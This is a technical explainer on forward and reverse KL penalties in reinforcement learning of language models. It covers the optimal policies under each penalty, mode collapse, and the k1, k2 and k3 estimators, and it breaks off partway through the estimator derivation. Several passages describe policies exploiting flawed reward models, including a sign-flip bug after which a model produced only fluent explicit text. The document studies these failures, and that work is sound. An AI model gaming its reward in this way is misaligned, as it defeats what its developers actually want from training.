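# Forward and reverse KL penalties, and how they are estimated, in reinforcement learning of language models

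## What is a KL penalty, and why is it added when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning of language models, a KL penalty is a term in the training objective that lowers the model's score as its outputs move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model that training started from. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers add the penalty because rewards are imperfect, and a model trained hard on them can lose fluency, variety or knowledge. Published versions optimise different things because they differ in the direction of the divergence, the formula that estimates it from sampled text, and whether the estimate goes into the reward or the training loss.

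### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To sample a response, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product,

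$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here each token is an action, so the policy $\pi$ is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

A reward $R(x,y)$ is a number attached to a finished response. It may come from a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem (1 if right, 0 if wrong), or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. Training tries to raise the expected reward, the average of $R$ over responses sampled from the policy. Drawing a token at random is not a differentiable step, so ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through it. The policy-gradient rule gets round this with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. With $\theta$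 for the model's parameters,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over samples, so a program can estimate it by sampling responses and scoring them. The program then updates the parameters to raise the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward.

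In practice, the code weights each response's $\nabla \log \pi$ by its reward minus a baseline $b$. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero under the policy. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response therefore reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value. One common baseline is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose we sample four answers to a maths problem, and the one right answer gets reward 1 while the others get 0. The right answer has weight $1 - 0 = 1$, and each wrong one has weight $0 - 1/3 = -1/3$, so the update pushes the probability of the right answer up and the probabilities of the wrong ones down.

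This short form of the rule assumes that the reward does not itself depend on $\theta$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version, in which the gradient has an additional term, the average of $\nabla f$, if the averaged quantity $f$ depends on the parameters. A KL penalty depends on them because its formula contains $\pi$. Training code often computes only one of the two terms, which is harmless for some estimators but not for others.

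### The divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from another distribution is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the log of the ratio of $P$'s probability to the other distribution's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

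The order of the arguments matters, because the first distribution sets how much each outcome counts. Take a question with two acceptable answers, A and B. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9 \ln \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

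$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi) = 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

If training pushes the probability of B down to 0.01, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ becomes 0.64 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$ becomes 1.61. As the probability of B approaches zero, the first levels off at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the second grows without limit. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is usually called the reverse KL and averages over the policy's samples, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$ is called the forward KL and averages over the reference's samples.

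### The penalised objective

The standard objective uses the reverse direction. For each prompt, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write it, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

and then averages over prompts. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and distance from the reference. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they merge into one modified reward, the form that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used:

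$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, their setting for one news-summarisation task, a response with reward 1 scores $1 - 0.1 \ln 20 \approx 0.70$ if training has made it 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and about 1.07 if training has made it half as likely. The penalty therefore lowers the scores of responses that have become more likely and raises the scores of those that have become less likely.

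The divergence above is a sequence-level KL, between distributions over whole responses. It breaks down into token-level KLs, between distributions over the next token after a given text. Both models multiply token probabilities, so the log-ratio for a response is a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

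Now average over responses from the policy. Hold the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ fixed and average the $t$-th term over the next token. The result is, by definition, the token-level KL at that point in the text. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

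The texts $y_{<t}$ come from the policy, so the KL at each token is weighted by how often the policy produces the text before it. In a two-token version of the two-answer example, the models give the second token the same probabilities after A, but after B the KL between them is again 0.37 nats. The policy produces B one time in ten, so the sequence-level KL is $0.37 + 0.1 \times 0.37 \approx 0.40$. If the texts came from the reference, which produces B half the time, the KL after B would count five times as much.

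Each token-level KL is a sum over the vocabulary, and a program can compute it exactly because both networks output the whole next-token distribution. The outer average is over all possible responses, which are too many to enumerate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, put their number at $V^{T_{\max}}$, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a maximum length of $T_{\max}$. The models that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote only 24 tokens in some tasks, which already gives about $7 \times 10^{112}$ possible continuations. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens in their maths runs. Training code therefore samples a few responses per prompt and estimates the KL from those, most often with one of three per-token formulas known as k1, k2 and k3.

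### What the penalty is for

The oldest reason for the penalty is to keep what the model learned from data. A reward usually measures one property of a text and leaves out others, such as grammar or staying on topic. Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model, already tuned on books, to continue passages of fiction, with a reward from a classifier that scored how positive the text was. One passage ended with "He had given her so much and she". Before this training, the model continued with "had been unable to give it back". After training without a penalty, both of the continuations they printed began with an exclamation mark and then "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In their experiments with human raters, the penalty was part of the task. The raters judged style, and the KL term was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

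Those two near-identical continuations also show a loss of variety. The reverse KL penalty works against this because the negative of the reverse KL equals the average of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's outputs plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out those outputs are. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) compares the objective with and without the entropy term. Without it, the best policy is deterministic and always produces the same sequence, whereas with the full KL the best policy stays random.

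The penalty is also meant to limit exploitation of a flawed reward. A reward model learns from human comparisons of particular texts, at first mostly samples from the original model, and its scores are reliable only for similar texts. A policy that moves far from the original model can produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward was valid. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), uses its penalty to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model.

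A KL penalty gives only partial protection, because it can keep text close to the reference's language without correcting a faulty reward. In one run that Ziegler and colleagues describe, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training optimised for negative sentiment while still holding the model to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

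In InstructGPT, the penalised models still got worse on some public language benchmarks. The researchers repaired this by adding a separate term, weighted by a coefficient $\gamma$, that trained the policy on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This term is, up to a constant, a forward KL from the pretraining data to the policy, so InstructGPT in effect combined both directions of KL, with a different target for each.

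Finally, people credit the penalty with stabilising training. Zhang and colleagues list preventing destructive updates among its uses. Shah and colleagues found that when the samples came from an out-of-date copy of the policy, training was unstable without a penalty but steady with some versions of it. However, a tight penalty also limits how much reward the policy can earn. Ziegler and colleagues found that the further they let the policy drift, the higher its reward and the less natural its text.

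### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty predates large language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence models. They trained recurrent networks on melodies and on text encodings of molecules, kept a frozen copy of each network as the prior, and then trained the networks further with rewards for goals such as following the rules of music theory. They used variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next token. They divided the reward by a constant $c$, whereas later papers multiply the KL by $\beta$, but the trade-off is the same when $\beta = c$.

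In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to transformer language models and rewards learned from human preferences. They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and subtracted the penalty from the reward. InstructGPT did the same with GPT-3 in 2022, applying the penalty at each token. Its reference model had already been fine-tuned on human demonstrations, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had used the language model from before any training on human feedback.

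When the penalty is part of the reward, the code treats the KL estimate as a constant, so the penalty affects training only through the policy gradient. In 2024, the DeepSeekMath paper by Shao and colleagues moved the penalty into the loss, where it is differentiated along with the other terms. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe GRPO as placing a k3 estimate directly in the training objective. Shah and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used the same approach.

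Present-day code grew out of these papers, but practitioners now differ on whether to use the penalty. Shah and colleagues cite work from 2025 that argues for dropping it, both to let the model explore further and to save memory, since the penalty needs the reference model's probabilities for every sampled token. The case for dropping it is probably strongest where a program checks the answers, since a checker is usually harder to fool than a learned reward model.

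### Names that differ between papers

The papers that analyse these penalties do not share a vocabulary, and in one case the same word has opposite meanings.

| Used here | Tang and Munos | Zhang and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | KL | reverse KL | reverse KL |
| forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$ | reverse KL | forward KL | forward KL |
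| k1 | vanilla | k1 | K1, or naïve |
| k2 | squared | k2 | K2, or squared |
| k3 | variance reduced | k3 | K3, or Schulman |

Tang and Munos treat $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the ordinary divergence and call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$ "reverse". When they write that a popular implementation ends up minimising the reverse KL, they mean what this report calls the forward KL.

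Zhang and colleagues define forward and reverse KL as this report does, but they call the forward KL "zero-forcing", a term that usually refers to the reverse KL. The reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference, so minimising it forces the policy's probability for that response to zero. Zhang and colleagues give the standard description of the forward KL, that it encourages the policy to cover everything the reference can produce. This tendency is usually called mass-covering. The reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking because it tends to concentrate the policy on some of the reference's likely outputs.

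## What would an exact forward or reverse KL penalty do to the policy?

Suppose training could compute the KL penalty exactly and turn the policy into any distribution over responses. Each direction of KL would then have one best policy for a given prompt, with a short formula that depends only on the rewards, the reference and $\beta$. Comparing the two formulas shows the effect of the direction alone, without sampling error or coding mistakes.

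### The two best policies

Fix a prompt and write $R(y)$ for the reward of response $y$. Written as sums over responses, the standard objective with the reverse KL is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise $J$. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore have the same value $c$ for every response:

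$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = c.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi^*_{\text{rev}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

In words: multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, then divide by $Z$ so that the total is one.

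Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same result without calculus. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*_{\text{rev}}$ into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*_{\text{rev}})$ and rearranging gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*_{\text{rev}}).$$

The KL term on the right is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*_{\text{rev}}$, so that policy is the only maximiser. The identity still holds when the model cannot represent $\pi^*_{\text{rev}}$.

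With the forward KL the penalty is $\beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$. The same argument, with $\lambda$ for the common value of the derivative, gives

$$R(y) + \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)}.$$

In general, $\lambda$ has no closed form, but it is easy to compute. It must exceed the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative. Above that point, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, and exactly one value makes the sum equal to one. A binary search can find this value between the largest value of $R(y) + \beta \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and the highest reward plus $\beta$.

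Tang and Munos use this formula for language models and credit it to Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. That paper is about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead through a tree of moves, using a hand-designed rule to pick which move to examine next. Grill and colleagues showed that the share of the search each move receives approximates $\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}$, with the network's own move probabilities as the reference.

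### An example with three answers

For example, the reference might answer a question with a wrong answer (reward 0) with probability 0.70, a common right answer (reward 1) with probability 0.25, and a rare right answer (reward 1) with probability 0.05. The best policies for several values of $\beta$ are below, with the probabilities in the same order.

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
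| 10 | 0.679, 0.268, 0.054 | 0.678, 0.268, 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.240, 0.633, 0.127 | 0.289, 0.592, 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001, 0.833, 0.167 | 0.068, 0.777, 0.155 |
| 0.01 | about $10^{-43}$, 0.833, 0.167 | 0.007, 0.828, 0.166 |

The forward-KL row for $\beta = 0.5$ can be checked by hand. The condition $0.35/\lambda + 0.15/(\lambda - 1) = 1$ reduces to a quadratic whose larger root is $\lambda \approx 1.211$, which gives $0.35/1.211 \approx 0.289$.

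The two directions give almost the same policy when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, the wrong answer is much more likely under the forward KL. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the wrong answer's probability shrinks in proportion to $\beta$ under the forward KL, at about $0.7\beta$ here, and like $e^{-1/\beta}$ under the reverse KL.

The two right answers stay at a ratio of 5 to 1 in every cell, because each formula multiplies the reference probability by a number that depends only on the reward, and the two answers have the same reward. So neither exact penalty drops a mode among equally rewarded answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, both best policies approach the reference restricted to its right answers. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model and proves that, of all policies that are always right, it has the smallest reverse KL from the reference. With no penalty, every mixture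 of the two right answers earns a reward of 1, including a policy that gives only the rare one. Even a very small penalty would break that tie in favour of the reference's proportions if the optimisation were exact.

Suppose the rare right answer earns 0.9 instead of 1, perhaps because the scorer deducts for its format. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reverse KL gives the common and rare right answers probabilities of 0.931 and 0.069, odds of about 14 to 1. The forward KL gives them 0.893 and 0.039, odds of about 23 to 1, even though it is usually described as the direction that keeps everything. At low $\beta$, $\lambda$ is only just above the top reward (1.028 here), so a small shortfall in reward increases $\lambda - R(y)$ by a large factor. The forward KL keeps more probability on clearly worse answers than the reverse KL does, but it can keep less on answers that are nearly as good as the best.

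Under either penalty, the policy puts almost all its probability on one answer if the reward gap is large enough. Suppose the best answer has reference probability 0.25 and all other answers earn the same lower reward. The best answer reaches 99% probability when the reward gap is about 5.7 times $\beta$ under the reverse KL, and about 75 times $\beta$ under the forward KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version for KL penalties. It groups responses into strategies, which are sets of responses that parameter updates tend to raise or lower together. Once the reward gap between the best two strategies exceeds a finite multiple of $\beta$, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. The argument approximates early training as a fixed optimisation problem with one effective reward per strategy, and the theorem does not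 apply when the top two strategies tie.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the reverse-KL optimum gives every answer a non-zero probability, and concludes that a penalised model cannot collapse. This looks like the opposite result, but both theorems are correct. The guarantee means little at low $\beta$, because a probability of $10^{-43}$ also satisfies it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an account that fits the arithmetic better. The reward term pulls the policy towards a few outcomes, the KL penalty only opposes that pull, and $\beta$ determines how far the policy moves towards them.

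### The cost of dropping old behaviour and of adding new

The two directions also differ in which changes they penalize heavily. If the policy drops an answer that the reference gives with probability 0.25 and scales up all other responses proportionally, each remaining response becomes $1/0.75$ times as likely, so the reverse KL is $\ln(1/0.75) \approx 0.29$ nats. The forward KL, as in the earlier two-answer example, grows without limit as the answer's probability falls to zero, and is about 2.9 nats when that probability is one in a million.

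Now add something. Let the policy put 1% of its probability on an output that the reference would produce once in $10^{20}$ samples. The reverse KL is

$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{10^{-20}} + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.40 \text{ nats},$$

while the forward KL is only $\ln(1/0.99) \approx 0.01$ nats. If the policy puts half of its probability on that output, the reverse KL rises to 22 nats and the forward KL to 0.69.

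So a forward KL penalty discourages the policy from abandoning outputs that the reference produces, but barely restrains new behaviour. A reverse KL penalty strongly discourages outputs that are very unlikely under the reference, but only weakly discourages the policy from abandoning the reference's usual outputs.

The two penalties differ most when the reward has a flaw. Suppose every ordinary response to some prompt earns 0, and one strange output with reference probability $10^{-20}$ earns 1 because of a scoring error. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the reverse KL gives the strange output a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, which reaches one half only when $\beta$ falls to about 0.02. Under the forward KL at $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives it a probability of 90%. A run would almost never sample such an output at the start, so training might not find it. But if a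 series of less unlikely outputs leads towards it, a forward KL penalty does little to stop the drift. This weakness is most serious when the reward comes from a learned model.

Published descriptions of the two directions mostly agree with these sums. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that the forward KL penalises a policy that gives almost no probability to something the reference does often. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the reverse KL as discouraging outputs that are unlikely under the reference. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) calls the forward KL the much softer restraint, since it penalises only the discarding of plausible tokens, and describes the reverse KL as penalising any deviation. Its claim about the forward KL is right if the concern is room for new behaviour.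 Its claim about the reverse KL is too strong, because removing a quarter of the reference's behaviour gives a reverse KL of only 0.29 nats. Experiments have given mixed results on which property helps more in training.

### Where mode-seeking comes from

When several answers earn the same reward, the exact optimum under a reverse KL penalty does not converge on one of them, as the constant 5 to 1 ratio shows. This contradicts the claim by Li and colleagues that the mode-seeking nature of the reverse KL "theoretically forces the policy to converge on a single high-probability solution". Mode-seeking can still occur when $\beta$ is low and rewards are unequal, as above, or when the model cannot represent the best policy.

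A small example shows how that second source works. Each response is two tokens, each A or B. AA and BB are correct, AB and BA are wrong, and the reference gives all four equal probability. The filtered model gives AA and BB probability 1/2 each. The policy can only sample the two tokens independently, with the same probability $p$ of an A. Because its second token cannot depend on its first, it is always correct only if it always produces AA or always produces BB.

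Fitting this limited policy to the filtered model by minimising the reverse KL, from policy to filtered model, selects a single mode. This KL is infinite unless $p$ is 0 or 1, because at any other $p$ the policy sometimes writes a wrong answer, which the filtered model never does. The forward KL, from filtered model to policy, is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where the policy covers both right answers and is wrong half the time. Textbooks call these behaviours mode-seeking and mass-covering, respectively, when a limited model is fitted to a target with several modes.

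A KL penalty in reinforcement learning measures the policy's divergence from the reference rather than from a target, while the reward pulls the policy away from the reference. By Dymetman's identity, maximising the reward with a reverse KL penalty is still equivalent to a reverse-KL fit to $\pi^*_{\text{rev}}$, but using a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to a forward-KL fit to the filtered model. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the two-token example, the reverse penalty leads to $p \approx 0.99995$ (or its mirror image near 0), so the policy almost always writes AA and writes BB about twice in a billion responses. The forward penalty leads to $p \approx 0.947$, so the policy writes AA 90% of the time, a wrong answer 10% of the time and BB only 0.3% of the time. The policy settles on one answer under both penalties, but the forward penalty leaves much more probability on the other.

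Dymetman ran a larger version of this test. Responses were three tokens long from a vocabulary of three, which makes 27 sequences, and a response was right if its last token matched its first. The base model could take both earlier tokens into account when choosing the third. The policy could see only the second token, so it had no way to carry information from the first token to the last. All quantities came from exact enumeration, which rules out sampling error as an explanation. Starting from a base model that was right about 35% of the time, Dymetman optimised the reward with a reverse KL penalty for a range of $\beta$:

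- At $\beta = 0.2$, 97% of the probability was on three sequences, each of which repeated one token three times.
- At $\beta = 0.1$, 97% was on a single sequence.
- At $\beta = 0.01$, that sequence had 99.6%.

At the smallest values of $\beta$, the policy's entropy was about 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model. Within the same limited family of policies, the best forward-KL fit to the filtered model kept its variety but was right only about 39% of the time. Policies in this family had to trade coverage for accuracy, and a small $\beta$ favored accuracy.

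Do real language models have this limitation? For the best policy, the probability of the next token equals the reference's probability multiplied by a correction factor. The factor compares how well the reference would do, on average, if it continued after that token with how well it would do from the current position:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g(R) \mid y_{\le t}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g(R) \mid y_{<t}]},$$

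where $g(R)$ is $e^{R/\beta}$ for the reverse KL and $\beta/(\lambda - R)$ for the forward KL. To follow this rule on a long maths problem, the network would need to know after every token how likely the reference is to reach the right answer from there. Memorising one good solution is far easier. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered model. He presents the step from there to mode collapse in large models as a qualitative prediction and not a theorem, which seems right. A network with billions of parameters is much less limited than one that sees a single previous token, and how far it falls short of the best policy is unknown.

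The remaining source of collapse is imperfect optimisation. Dymetman removed the restriction so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient descent from the base model still led to collapse at small $\beta$. Early in training, the reward gradient was steep enough to bring the policy close to a single answer before the penalty could spread it out. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, so the final policy depended on the starting point as well as the objective.

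A forward KL penalty pushes the policy to cover whichever distribution comes first in the KL, so whether it helps a model retain knowledge depends on which distribution that is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the new training data first and argues that mode-seeking, the behavior of reverse KL, helps a model retain knowledge. In its example, a forward-KL fit stretches the policy to cover the new data and pulls probability away from what it did before, whereas a reverse-KL fit can move one mode towards the new target and leave the others alone. Li and colleagues argue that forward KL is the direction that retains knowledge, which is compatible with the textbook's claim because they put the original model first.

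### Close to the reference, the two directions agree

The table of optima showed almost identical policies at $\beta = 10$. A short expansion explains why. Write the policy as a small relative change to the reference, $\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)(1 + \varepsilon(y))$. Both distributions sum to one, so $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\varepsilon(y) = 0$. Expanding the logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon(y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}\varepsilon(y)^3 + \dots\Big],$$

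$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon(y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon(y)^3 + \dots\Big].$$

Forward and reverse KL have the same quadratic term and first differ in the cubic term. If a policy moves from 0.50 and 0.50 on two answers to 0.55 and 0.45, the quadratic approximation gives 0.00500 nats, the reverse KL is 0.00501 and the forward KL is 0.00503. The best policies under the two penalties are also nearly the same when $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward. Both are approximately $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,[1 + (R(y) - \bar{R})/\beta]$, where $\bar{R}$ is the reference's average reward. For the wrong answer in the three-answer example at $\beta = 10$, this gives a probability of $0.7 \times 0.97 = 0.679$.

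In a toy problem with 100 possible outputs and random rewards, Tang and Munos trained one policy with a correct reverse-KL gradient and another with a gradient that on average follows the forward KL. As they increased the number of samples per step, the policy with the forward-KL gradient approached $\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}$, while its distance from $\pi^*_{\text{rev}}$ stopped shrinking. When they repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with maths problems and a reward for matching the correct answer, the two gradients produced nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL. They speculated that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction. They expected a difference in long runs where the policy moves far from the reference.

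The approximation holds only if $\varepsilon$ is small for whole responses. If the next-token distributions have an average KL of 0.001 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens accumulates 1 nat of sequence-level KL. Two policies can therefore be almost the same at each token but differ enough over a whole response for the direction of the KL to matter.

### Penalties between the two directions

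Forward and reverse KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Choose a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ and let $u(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Then

$$D_f(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\big(u(y)\big).$$

The function $f$ determines the penalty for making a response $u$ times as likely as it was. Setting $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the reverse KL, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives the forward KL. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KLs from each of the two distributions to their midpoint, so it is symmetric.

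The $\alpha$-divergences form a continuous path between the two KLs. One common convention uses

$$f_\alpha(u) = \frac{u^\alpha - \alpha u - (1 - \alpha)}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)},$$

which tends to the forward KL as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and to the reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The midpoint $\alpha = 1/2$ is, up to a constant factor, the divergence that Grill and colleagues found behind UCT, an older search rule than AlphaZero's.

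The costs of the two changes above, in nats, under each penalty are:

| Penalty | $f(u)$ | Dropping an answer of reference probability 0.25 | Putting 1% on an output of reference probability $10^{-20}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | $u \log u$ | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| $\alpha = 1/2$ | $2 + 2u - 4\sqrt{u}$ | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[u \log u - (u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\big]$ | 0.10 | 0.003 |
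| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | no limit | 0.01 |

When the policy is close to the reference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of either KL. Multiplying its entries by four makes the comparison fair and gives about 0.38 and 0.014.

The same derivation of the best policy works for the whole family. Setting the derivative equal across responses gives $R(y) - \beta f'(u(y)) = c$. If $f$ is strictly convex, two responses with the same reward must have the same $u$, so every such penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the reference's proportions. The choice of $f$ determines how fast the probabilities of worse answers fall as $\beta$ shrinks. For an $\alpha$-divergence with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a wrong answer's probability falls like $\beta^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. The exponent is close to 1 near the forward KL ($\alpha = 0$), equals 2 at the midpoint, and grows without bound towards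 the reverse KL ($\alpha = 1$), where the decay is exponential in $1/\beta$. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.068 under the forward KL, 0.023 at the midpoint, and 0.0001 under the reverse KL.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, however far the policy moves. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty can lower the objective by at most 0.07, so a larger reward gain can outweigh the penalty for any change, including abandoning everything the reference does. The theorem by Huang and colleagues shows that a fixed Jensen-Shannon penalty, like a fixed KL penalty, stops restraining the policy once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$.

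## How do k1, k2 and k3 estimate the KL from sampled tokens, and how accurate are they?

The optimal policies described so far assume that training can compute the KL exactly. In practice, training uses a few sampled responses and records the probabilities that the policy and the reference gave each sampled token. An estimator is a formula that estimates the KL from these probabilities.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a post on his website, compared the three formulas that most training code now uses. He gave several reasons for not summing over all outcomes: the sum can take too much computation or memory, it may have no closed form, and code is simpler if it stores only the log-probability of what was sampled. He thought the last reason acceptable when the KL is only a diagnostic that researchers watch during a run. He therefore judged the formulas by how well they measure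 the KL, but a formula can do that well and still give the wrong gradient when code differentiates it.

### The three formulas

For a token sampled from the policy, let $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ be the reference's probability divided by the policy's. Schulman's estimates of the reverse KL are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

k1 equals $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the quantity that the KL averages, so it is unbiased. It is also noisy: Schulman points out that k1 is negative for about half of the samples, so large positive and negative values must cancel to leave the small true KL.

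To reduce the noise, k3 adds a control variate, a quantity with a known mean of zero that tends to be high when k1 is low. The quantity is $r - 1$. Under the policy, the mean of $r$ is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 1,$$

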